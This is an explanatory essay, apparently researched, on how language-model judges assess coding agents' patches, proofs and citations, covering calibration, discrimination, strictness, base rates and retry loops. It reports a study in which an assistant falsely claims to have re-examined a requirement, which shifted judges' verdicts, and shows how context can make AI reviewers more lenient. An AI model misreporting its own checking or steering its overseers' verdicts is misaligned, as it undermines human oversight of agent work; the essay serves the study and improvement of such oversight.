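Kaddour and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question on coding agents. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Gemini on 22% and Claude on 27%. Each model then reviewed its own patches and estimated the chance that each one was correct. Reviewers could read and search the code but not change it.

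The ordinary prompt asked only for the probability. The bug-finding prompt told the reviewer that its job was to find problems, and had it look for flaws and report them before giving a number. Besides AUROC, which measures discrimination, the table below uses three measures:

- *Overconfidence* is the average estimate minus the actual success rate.
- *Calibration error* is the average gap between estimates and success rates when patches with similar estimates are grouped together.
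- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

| Model | Reviewer | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Ordinary | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Bug-finding | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
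| Gemini 3 Pro | Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Bug-finding | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Bug-finding | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Bug-finding made every model less overconfident and better calibrated. The share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%, so with a cutoff at 70%, the false acceptance rate would drop sharply. Kaddour and colleagues don't give this share for correct patches, but the estimates for those fell too, so false rejections probably rose. A bug-finding review cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one, because it took about 23 steps instead of 13.

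One of their examples shows a real improvement in judgement. A patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition to the list of fields to fetch and gave the patch 85%. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the output and gave it 25%. But the AUROC figures are much less encouraging. GPT's did not improve, and of the five intervals in the table, only the one for Claude's bug-finding reviewer lies above 0.5.

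### Separating shift from signal

Kaddour and colleagues subtracted each patch's bug-finding estimate from its ordinary one and averaged these drops in confidence separately for correct and failed patches. The average drop should be the same for both groups if looking for bugs only lowers the critic's confidence overall, and larger for failed patches if it also helps the critic distinguish them from correct ones.

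| Model | Average fall, correct patches | Average fall, failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The bug-finding prompt only shifted GPT's estimates. Kaddour and colleagues confirmed this with Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts stated probabilities using an S-shaped curve fitted to past outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary estimates, it cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt, which cost more than twice as much as a review. But even an error of 0.01 is little evidence that the reviewer is useful. A reviewer that gave every patch a 35% chance of being correct would have a calibration error of zero but would not help choose which patches to accept.

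For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed patches than on correct ones, as we would expect if bug-finding adds information. But the evidence is weak. If there were no real difference, gaps this large would turn up by chance 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude. Gemini had only 22 correct patches and Claude only 27, so a few patches could change the result.

Comparing average drops in the estimates can also mislead, because a rescaling that lowers middling estimates more than high ones can widen the gap between failed and correct patches without changing their order. AUROC depends only on the order, so Claude's rise from 0.55 to 0.64 is better evidence of improved judgement than the difference in drops. If that rise is real, it is large enough to be useful. Assuming the estimates for failed and correct patches follow normal distributions with equal spread, a reviewer set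 to accept half of the failed patches would reject 43% of the correct ones at an AUROC of 0.55 and 31% at 0.64.

The extra discrimination may not come from finding bugs. Kaddour and colleagues also had each model estimate its chance of success before any patch existed, from the task and the original code alone. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. The bug-finding reviewer was therefore no better than these estimates for Claude, and looked slightly worse for GPT. Both the reviews and the estimates may mostly have reflected how hard the tasks were.

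Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts ordinary reviewers from the difficulty of the task, and that looking for bugs counteracts this distraction. One reviewer gave a 45% chance of success before work began on a dark-mode setting for the web browser qutebrowser, because the agent might not know the exact name the browser engine used. After seeing a tidy patch, a reviewer gave it 82%, but the patch failed. If so, looking for bugs would still improve on ordinary review by restoring judgement that the ordinary prompt had impaired.

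### Why doubt looks good when most attempts fail

Claude's ordinary reviewer gave patches an average 61% chance of being correct, but 27% were. Anything that lowers such estimates brings them closer to the truth on average, whether or not the reviewer doubts the right patches.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Subtracting the same amount δ from every estimate changes the Brier score by

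δ² − 2δ × overconfidence

Claude's overconfidence was 0.34, and its average estimate fell by 0.14. Subtracting 0.14 from every estimate would have lowered its Brier score by about 0.08, compared with the actual fall of 0.10. The same calculation accounts for 0.08 of GPT's 0.09 improvement and all of Gemini's 0.14. It ignores the limits at 0% and 100% and relies on rounded published figures, but it suggests that better judgement explains little of the improvement.

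Elsewhere in the same study, Claude's calibration improved as it grew more doubtful, even though it got worse at telling successful runs from failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues had reviewers watch runs in progress and estimate the chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, without telling them to be skeptical. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and its calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.21. Over the same period its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Its confidence fell slightly further in runs that went on to succeed (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

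A more skeptical estimate can be better calibrated but worse at telling successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues combined GPT's estimates from before and after the patch. Taking the higher of the two gave the model's best AUROC, 0.68, but its worst calibration error, 0.44. Taking the lower reduced the calibration error to 0.32 but gave an AUROC of 0.57. With 100 tasks, these AUROC differences could be due to chance.

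*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar overconfidence with three ways of asking agents how sure they were. It recommends using the stated confidence to rank attempts, and treating it as a probability only after rescaling it against actual outcomes.

### A worked example with proofs

Simple arithmetic on the proof-checking results of Huang and colleagues can show how much of the change came from rejecting more proofs overall and how much came from better distinguishing faulty proofs from sound ones. The results are useful here because the method's strictness comes from its voting rule, under which a single veto rejects a proof, and not from its wording. For GPT-5-mini, the share of faulty proofs caught rose from 67.5% to 84.2%, and the false rejection rate rose from 7.7% to 14.3%.

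The position of the threshold, usually written c, comes from the same two rates as d′:

c = −½ × [z(share of faulty proofs caught) + z(false rejection rate)]

A c of zero puts the threshold halfway between the peaks of the two humps. A positive c means the judge leans towards acceptance, and a negative c means it leans towards rejection.

| | z(faulty proofs caught) | z(false rejection rate) | d′ | c |
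|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0.45 | −1.43 | 1.88 | 0.49 |
| Up to seven checks, any of which can veto | 1.00 | −1.07 | 2.07 | 0.03 |

Discrimination (d′) rose by 0.19, and the threshold moved by 0.45, from a clear lean towards acceptance to almost exactly the middle. If a single review kept its d′ of 1.88 but became strict enough to reject 14.3% of correct proofs, it would catch about 79% of the faulty ones. Strictness alone would therefore account for about 12 of the 17 percentage points gained in faults caught, and better discrimination for about 5.

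Those last 5 points depend on the assumption behind d′ that the evidence is equally spread out for correct and wrong answers. This failed in all 42 conditions of Cacioli's question-answering study, where the evidence was always more spread out for correct answers. In most conditions, the spread for wrong answers was between 0.52 and 0.84 times the spread for correct ones. If the ratio for proofs were about 0.65, both rows of the table could come from one judge that moved its threshold, with no change in discrimination. Two pairs of error rates aren't enough to tell this apart from a real gain.

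The gain is also uncertain because of sampling error. With about 150 proofs of each kind, each d′ would have a standard error of nearly 0.2. The full set of 1,000 proofs, which includes these 300, gives a slightly smaller rise, from 1.80 to 1.94. Wrong labels are a reason to think the gain is larger than measured, since half of the apparent false rejections that Huang and colleagues examined for this model turned out to be real errors. On balance, a modest gain in discrimination seems likely, but the rates alone don't prove it.

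### Context moves the threshold too

Developers can make a critic stricter on purpose, for example by steering its activations, as Zhou and colleagues did. The wording of the standard also has a large effect. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict rubric with a lenient one, four judge models changed 32% to 70% of their verdicts, and at least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". Even on items with a clear answer, 30% to 68% of verdicts changed. Material unrelated to the quality of the work can also change how strict a critic is, without anyone intending it.

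In the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, for example, the five judges always saw the same instructions, recommendation and reviews, including the review that exposed a planted error. Only the assistant's account of its own checking changed. The judges saw either no account, a short summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a version in which the assistant also claimed to have re-examined one particular requirement. That claim was false when the recommendation was flawed.

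Such claims made the judges more suspicious. Between the first version and the last, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B, but by only about 10 points for two Claude Opus models. Across all five models, c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, because the longest account had no more effect than the slightly shorter one below it.

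In about 60% of the false rejections, the judge said it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated this complaint and sharply reduced false rejections, but their rate still rose with the level of detail, from 5% to 30% for Gemma. In many of the remaining false rejections, the judge treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed. Some skeptical prompts impose this rule deliberately.

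Qwen's results also show a limit of rescaling. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. A developer could not use those scores to pick out the mistaken rejections and reverse them.

Context can also make a judge more lenient. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check step-by-step maths solutions. Before some of the checks, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had audited a different problem and then made a repair. Compared with an equally long exchange about something else, this lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording.

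Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran the same checks on faulty solutions, so they could separate strictness from discrimination. In all 15 combinations, the threshold for acceptance was lower with an earlier exchange than without one, and 13 of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′, the measure of discrimination, remained significant, but the test for d′ was only half as sensitive. Since 13 of the 15 estimates for d′ were slightly positive, a small gain in discrimination is still possible.

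Ministral 3 14B is the clearest case. Its false rejection rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and its false acceptance rate rose from 3.1% to 4.3%, so d′ stayed at about 1.4. The change was still useful because the model had been far too strict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 of its original false rejections by hand and found that the model was wrong in 41. Shifting the threshold alone can therefore improve a judge's decisions, but the same shift can harm them if the judge was already too lenient.

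The direction of these effects is hard to predict. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested twelve models on batches of yes-or-no judgements and found that earlier answers in a conversation shifted later ones in the same direction, by about five percentage points on average. Earlier "no" answers had about one and a half times the effect of earlier "yes" answers. This suggests that a judge that has just reported an error should become stricter, yet Ministral became more lenient after such an exchange than after an ordinary one. One of the two Gemma models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri had screened out for not responding to framing became slightly stricter after the audit and repair.

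A developer comparing a skeptical critic with an ordinary judge has to keep everything else in the conversation the same. Otherwise, the agent's report or earlier rounds of repair may cause a difference that seems to come from the skeptical prompt.

### Comparing judges at the same acceptance rate

A fair test would have a skeptical reviewer and an ordinary reviewer assess the same work, then set the ordinary reviewer's cutoff so that both accept the same number of items. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patches are correct. An ordinary reviewer with its usual cutoff accepts 270 of the correct patches and 430 of the failed ones. A skeptical reviewer looking for bugs accepts 200 of each. Its false acceptance rate is lower (29% rather than 61%), but its false rejection rate is higher (33% rather than 10%).

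The bug-finding reviewer accepted 400 patches, so it should be compared with the 400 that the ordinary reviewer scored highest. If 200 of those are correct, the same number as in the bug-finding reviewer's 400, the bug-finding prompt only made the reviewer stricter. If only 170 are correct, the prompt also prevented 30 false acceptances and 30 false rejections. The two numbers must be equal because both sets contain 400 patches, so accepting one fewer incorrect patch means accepting one more correct one. This comparison avoids having to decide how many false rejections a false acceptance is worth, a question that makes most comparisons in this field hard to settle.

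Gulati and Wunder give the general formula:

share of accepted work that has failed = base failure rate × (1 − share of failed work rejected) / (1 − share of all work rejected)

When two judges assess the same work and reject the same amount, only the share of failed work that each one rejects can differ.

A test of skepticism should use the acceptance rate that the system will actually have. AUROC is simpler to compare, but it averages performance over every possible cutoff, including many that no developer would use. Gulati and Wunder compared an ordinary judge's score with a classifier that read the judge's internal activations. On one set of school maths problems, they could not establish a difference in AUROC. But when a person could review only 5% of the answers, the answers chosen by the classifier included 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than those chosen by the judge's score.

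Matching acceptance rates requires scores fine enough to rank the work. Gemini's estimates in the coding study clustered near 100%, which left many ties. Gulati and Wunder avoid most ties by using the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" before it answers. If a judge gives only verdicts, a developer can repeat the check and accept only work that passes every time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) varies the number of repetitions and plots the trade-off as a curve, so checkers can be compared at many levels of strictness.

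A developer can match acceptance rates without knowing which work is correct, and needs labels only to count the errors afterwards. Rescaling scores into accurate probabilities requires labels for the rescaling itself, and the correction can go out of date. When Li used a judge's error rates on one version of a coding agent to correct the judge's verdicts on the next, the average error in the estimated difference between versions grew from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Rescaling is an easy substitute for a skeptical prompt, but it needs new labels when the agent changes.

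The test should also give both reviewers the same budget. The bug-finding reviewer in the coding study took nearly twice as many steps, and the extra reading may have helped more than the suspicion. Two ordinary reviews together would have cost $0.46, less than one bug-finding review, so their average would be a natural baseline. Another baseline would be a single reviewer with neutral instructions to look for longer.

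Having several attempts at each task would help too. With one patch per task, a reviewer can score well just by recognising hard tasks, as the reviewers that saw no patch did. Recognising hard tasks does not help when every comparison is between a correct and a failed patch for the same task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measured a judge this way on 5,834 patches for 400 tasks and reports an average AUROC of 0.826 (interval 0.805 to 0.847). The intervals in the bug-finding study were about six times as wide. In a smaller comparison, the same judge's AUROC stayed between 0.751 and 0.754 whether its checklists averaged 10, 12 or 23 criteria, so longer checklists did not make it better at telling the patches apart.

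One hundred tasks are too few to detect the gains seen with Claude and Gemini. With one patch per task, a study would need roughly 400 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting Claude's rise in AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, and roughly 1,100 for Gemini's rise from 0.51 to 0.57. These estimates use a standard approximation and assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' AUROC estimates. Comparing the reviewers at a single acceptance rate would probably require even more tasks, because it uses less of the information in the scores.

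## How the agent's success rate decides whether stricter judging pays

Comparing two judges at the same acceptance rate shows which one is better at telling correct work from failed work. But a skeptical judge usually accepts less than the judge it replaces, and whether that helps depends on how much of the agent's work was correct. The more often the agent fails, the more faults a strict judge can catch and the less good work it can reject by mistake.

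Let b be the agent's base rate of success, t the share of correct work that the judge accepts (1 minus the false rejection rate), and f the false acceptance rate. Out of all attempts, the judge accepts a share bt that is correct and a share (1 − b)f that has failed, so

precision of acceptance = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The ratio of correct to failed work among the accepted items is [b/(1 − b)] × (t/f). A judge with a higher t/f therefore has better precision at every base rate. Making a judge stricter nearly always raises t/f, even if the judge gets no better at telling good work from bad, so strictness will seem to help if a developer reports only precision.

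To see whether it does help, we also have to count the correct work that the judge throws away. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. The average cost per attempt is

b(1 − t)R + (1 − b)fA

A stricter judge lowers both t and f. The fall in t costs b × (fall in t) × R, and the fall in f saves (1 − b) × (fall in f) × A. The stricter judge pays when the saving is larger, which means when

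(fall in f) / (fall in t) > [b / (1 − b)] × (R / A)

The left side describes the two judges, and the right side depends only on the agent's success rate and how much each mistake harms the user.

### Working it through with proofs

The proof-checking study behind the case for a single veto compared one GPT-5-mini review with up to seven checks, any of which could reject a proof. The stricter method lowered t, the share of correct proofs accepted, from 0.923 to 0.857, and f, the share of flawed proofs accepted, from about 0.325 to 0.158. The fall in f is about 2.5 times the fall in t. If rejecting a correct proof is as bad as accepting a flawed one, the stricter method is better when b/(1 − b) is below about 2.5, which means a base rate b below about 72%.

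| Base rate | Errors per 1,000, accepting everything | Errors, one review | Errors, up to seven checks | Precision, one review | Precision, up to seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 300 | 157 | 24% | 38% |
| 30% | 700 | 251 | 154 | 55% | 70% |
| 50% | 500 | 201 | 151 | 74% | 84% |
| 72% | 280 | 146 | 147 | 88% | 93% |
| 90% | 100 | 102 | 145 | 96% | 98% |

When the agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, the stricter method prevents 117 false acceptances per 1,000 attempts and adds 20 false rejections. When the agent succeeds on 90%, the method prevents 17 false acceptances and adds 59 false rejections. Precision improves in both cases, but total errors fall at the 30% success rate and rise at 90%.

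When the base rate is very high or very low, giving every piece of work the same verdict produces fewer errors than either judging method. With a 90% base rate, accepting everything makes 100 errors, slightly fewer than a single review. With a 10% base rate, rejecting everything also makes 100 errors, well below the stricter method's 157. But rejecting everything isn't sensible if someone needs the work, nor is accepting everything if failures do harm, so the consequences of each type of error matter as well as the total.

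Suppose a false acceptance does ten times as much harm as a false rejection. Counting each false rejection as one unit of harm, the stricter method reduces the total per 1,000 attempts from about 2,298 to 1,149 at a 30% base rate, and from 394 to 287 at 90%. The stricter method is now better at 90% too, and the break-even base rate rises to about 96%. If a false rejection instead did ten times as much harm as a false acceptance, the break-even rate would drop to about 20%.

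These break-even points are rough. The difference in t is only about ten proofs, and five fewer or five more would move the 72% to about 84% or 63%. The rates also come from mathematical proofs rather than agents' work, and the table assumes that they don't change with the base rate.

The same condition applies to other remedies. Writing down the standard before judging web and desktop tasks cut GPT-4.1 mini's false acceptance rate by 25 percentage points and raised its false rejection rate by 4. If the two errors are equally bad, that is worthwhile when the agent succeeds less than about 86% of the time. The agents in that study succeeded less than half of the time, so the change was clearly worthwhile. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain and fix the code it rejected, its false acceptance rate on HumanEval fell by 2.4 points and its false rejection rate rose by 47. By the same calculation,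 that is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds less than about 5% of the time.

About 92.5% of the student feedback that Jain and colleagues studied was valid, so b/(1 − b), the ratio of valid to invalid feedback, was above 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted much less of the invalid feedback than a typical judge did, but it would have made about twice as many errors overall, roughly 185 per 1,000 items compared with 93. Choosing it would make sense only if accepting bad feedback were more than five times as harmful as discarding good feedback.

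### Setting the cutoff from the base rate

If a judge gives a well-calibrated probability p that the work is correct, the costs determine where to put the cutoff. Accepting the work risks a loss of (1 − p)A and rejecting it risks a loss of pR, so the developer should accept when

p > A / (A + R)

With equal costs the cutoff is 50%. If a false acceptance is ten times as costly, it is about 91%.

The probability p already takes the agent's base rate of success into account. Suppose a judge finds evidence that is twice as likely to appear in correct work as in failed work. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the work has a 46% chance of being correct, and the judge should reject it if wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting work are equally bad. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the same evidence gives a 95% chance, and the judge should accept. When a developer replaces an agent with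 a better one, the old probabilities will be too low, even if the judge reads the evidence as well as before. The developer can correct them by multiplying the odds that the work is correct by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones.

If a developer instead puts the base rate in the judge's prompt, the model has to do this weighing itself, and irrelevant material in the conversation already shifts how strict it is. Doing the arithmetic outside the model avoids this problem, provided the model's probabilities are calibrated.

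### When faults are rare

A strict judge's rejections become unreliable when nearly all the work is sound. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect faulty references in bibliographies, including invented papers and real papers with the wrong authors. An audit found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Conferences have begun to screen submissions automatically.

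This benchmark treats a fault as the positive outcome, so its "detection rate" is 1 minus the false acceptance rate, and its "false positive rate" is our false rejection rate. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the faulty references and flagged 41.1% of the sound ones. On the main test set, where slightly more than half of the references were faulty, about 71% of its flags were correct. But Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic fault rate for conference submissions, and at that rate only about 4% of its flags would be correct. Out of 1,000 references, it would catch 17 of the 20 faulty ones and flag 403 sound ones.

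| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Flags that are right at a 2% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.4% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.9% | 70.2% | 3% |

Gemini's flags are the most reliable, but it misses more than half of the faulty references. Switching from Gemini to Sonnet lowers false acceptance by 44 points and raises false rejection by 11, a ratio of about 4. At a 2% fault rate, b/(1 − b) is 49, so the switch is worthwhile only if missing a faulty reference is at least 12 times as bad as a false flag. That may well be the case if a person can dismiss a false flag in a minute. GPT-5.1 makes more mistakes of both kinds than Sonnet, so Sonnet is the better choice at any base rate, however the two kinds of mistake are weighted.

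Kim and colleagues similarly recommend models with few false alarms when reviewers have little time, and models that catch more faults when a miss would be very harmful or a later human check can filter out the false alarms. Varying the fault rate between 1% and 5% changed how reliable the flags were, but it barely changed how the models ranked on reliability, because that ranking depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate.

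When Sonnet could look references up in databases, it caught 99% of the faulty ones but flagged 43% of the sound ones, compared with 13% without lookups in a run from the same period. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, though each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference for absence only if several databases lack it, and otherwise sending it to a person.

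### Error rates change with the task and the agent

The break-even calculation treats t and f as fixed properties of a judge. A reanalysis of public data in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, question difficulty correlated with both the share of right answers that a pool of eight judges accepted (0.54) and the share of wrong answers they accepted (0.65). Iyengar probably measures difficulty by how often the answering model succeeds, in which case the judges were more lenient on easier questions.

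A judge of coding agents' patches was also more lenient on easy issues. Iyengar predicted how often an agent would succeed on SWE-bench Verified when this judge chose among several of the agent's attempts. Letting the judge's error rates vary by issue cut the average prediction error from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

A judge's false acceptance rate also depends on how strong the agent is. On HumanEval, Iyengar treated the original tests as the judge and a more thorough set as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by success rate almost matched the ranking by false acceptance rate. This is probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which weak tests don't catch.

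For judges that give scores, much of this change may come from where the cutoff is set. Iyengar compared wrong answers to maths problems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the larger model's wrong answers. When the cutoffs were reset so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the larger model's wrong answers. A developer can therefore offset the effect by resetting the cutoff when the agent changes, which isn't possible with a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests.

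If false acceptance rises as the agent improves, strictness may remain worthwhile at higher success rates than the proof table suggests. At a base rate of 90%, with both kinds of error weighted equally, losing 6.6 points of t is worthwhile only if f falls by at least 59 points. The single review accepted only 32.5% of faulty proofs, so f could not fall that far even if a stricter judge caught every fault. But Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a checker whose false acceptance rate reached 83% as the answering model grew stronger, which leaves room for a fall of that size. It is unclear whether a stricter judge would catch the subtle faults.

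False acceptance also rises when the judge resembles the agent. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem and had models judge their own answers, those of related models and those of unrelated models. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and related models, but slightly fewer from unrelated models. A developer who upgrades both the agent and the judge to the same new model may therefore raise both the agent's success rate and the judge's false acceptance rate.

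Lu and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate on tasks that models found easier to solve. This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that judges are more lenient on easy tasks, because a lenient judge is automatically more accurate when most answers are right. Judges also helped more with sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

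### Strictness in a retry loop

So far a rejected piece of work has simply been lost. If the agent can try again until the judge accepts something, a false rejection costs another attempt instead. When the attempts are independent, the average number needed is

1 / (bt + (1 − b)f)

and the chance that the accepted result is correct equals the precision of acceptance. Strictness then buys precision at the price of more attempts. If the loop stops after N attempts and delivers nothing when the judge has accepted none of them, the chance of delivering a correct result is

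precision × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

where s is the share of attempts that the judge accepts. Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that makes all N attempts and picks one of the accepted results at random. The table applies it to the two proof-checking methods.

| | Base rate 30%, one review | Base rate 30%, up to seven checks | Base rate 90%, one review | Base rate 90%, up to seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
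| Average attempts until acceptance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Correct result, one attempt allowed | 28% | 26% | 83% | 77% |
| Correct result, two attempts | 41% | 42% | 94% | 94% |
| Correct result, three attempts | 48% | 52% | 96% | 97% |
| Correct result, no limit | 55% | 70% | 96% | 98% |

With a single attempt, the stricter method delivers fewer correct results whether the agent succeeds 30% or 90% of the time. It moves ahead on the second attempt at the 30% rate and on the third at the 90% rate. Even a developer whose agent is usually right may therefore have a reason to use a strict judge, as long as new attempts take few resources.

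Iyengar found the same pattern with real coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, accepting only patches that a judge scored above 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge had rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and the agent could not try again. This measure also counts a wrong patch and no patch as equal failures, so it gives no credit for rejecting a wrong one. Iyengar's method for choosing a cutoff from a small labelled sample used no judge for one attempt, a lenient cutoff for two, and a stricter one from four attempts onwards. On average, these choices came within 0.33 percentage points of the best cutoff in hindsight. With two or more attempts, submitting the judge's highest-scored patch did better than any cutoff.

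Lu and colleagues call the difference between precision and the base rate the *verifier gain*, since it is the most that unlimited retrying can add. The gain for the proofs at a 30% base rate is 25 points with one review and 40 with the stricter method. They tested this measure in real retry loops with 144 solver-judge pairs. The verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with up to ten attempts than with up to three, as expected of a limit.

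The weak assumption here is that attempts are independent. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from one mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

When the agent can never do a task, every acceptance is false. The single review would accept a wrong result after about 3 attempts on average, and the stricter method after about 6, so strictness mostly delays the failure. Suppose an agent always fails on 40% of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, for an overall base rate of 30%. With unlimited retries, the share of correct results is 44% with one review and 51% with the stricter method. Strictness adds about 6 points, compared with 15 when every task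 is equally hard.

A limit on attempts makes the strict judge more useful here. If the loop stops after three rejections and hands the task to a person, the single review lets a wrong result through on 69% of the impossible tasks, and the stricter method on 40%. These figures still assume that the judge's mistakes are independent across attempts, but a judge that overlooks a fault will probably overlook it again when the agent repeats it.

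The formulas also assume that the agent starts over on each attempt. In many loops, the agent revises its previous attempt in response to the objection, so a false rejection can lead it to damage correct work, as happened when agents faced false accusations. The success rate may then fall from one round to the next, and the harm from stricter judging goes beyond the extra attempts.

### Correcting a measured success rate

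A developer needs to know b to use any of this, and a judge's acceptance rate is a biased estimate of it. A judge with error rates accepts a share q = bt + (1 − b)f of the work. Solving for b gives

b = (q − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models as judges. If the single proof review accepts 60% of an agent's attempts, the corrected success rate is (0.60 − 0.325) / (0.923 − 0.325), or 46%. The stricter method would accept about 48% of the same attempts, but its corrected estimate would also be 46%.

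A judge's leniency therefore does not in itself harm the estimate of an agent's success rate. The estimate's accuracy depends on the gap between t and f, because the correction divides by it. A typical judge in the student-feedback study has t at 96% and f at 75%, a gap of 0.21. With that gap, an error of one percentage point in the judge's measured acceptance rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimated success rate.

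Measuring the judge's error rates requires work that people have already labelled, and those labels could have been used to check the agent directly. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. For the same precision, calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On a similar test with images, it took fewer in none of them. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time about GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would take four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly.

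At a base rate of 46%, the formula that Choi and colleagues use implies that the single proof review would need about 1.6 times as many labels as direct checking, and the stricter method about 1.06 times as many. This comparison leaves out the judge's own verdicts and any extra work needed to find enough correct and failed examples to label. Calibration can still save labels if a developer reuses the error rates for many agents and those rates stay the same from one agent to the next.

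A judge's error rates often change when the agent changes. If the single review's false acceptance rate had risen by ten points with a new agent and the developer kept correcting with the old rate, a true success rate of 46% would appear as 55%. Li's web and coding experiments showed that outdated corrections can be badly misleading after such a change.

Jain and colleagues use a regression to correct many judges at once. Their study has 14 writers and 14 judges, which gives 196 acceptance rates. The regression predicts each rate with the same equation, using the writer's share of valid feedback and the judge's two error rates. It then finds the 42 values, one per writer and two per judge, that best fit the observed rates while staying close to the values that human labels support.

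The regression needs human labels. Without any, its largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one writer, it did about as well as the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its error was 1.2 points. Only six writers had human labels, so the 1.2-point figure is the average error when each writer in turn was left out and estimated from the other five. The six writers' success rates were also similar, between 86.5% and 95.4%, so guessing the average of the other five would have given a mean error of only about 2.3 points. The regression did better than that, but it was not tested on an agent that usually fails.

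Repeated votes from a judge can sometimes be used to estimate the base rate and both error rates without labels. If a judge votes ten times on each item, correct items should mostly receive many acceptances and failed items few. The sizes of the two groups can then be used to estimate the base rate, and their average acceptance rates to estimate t and f. Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* with seven open models that judged whether answers matched a reference answer.

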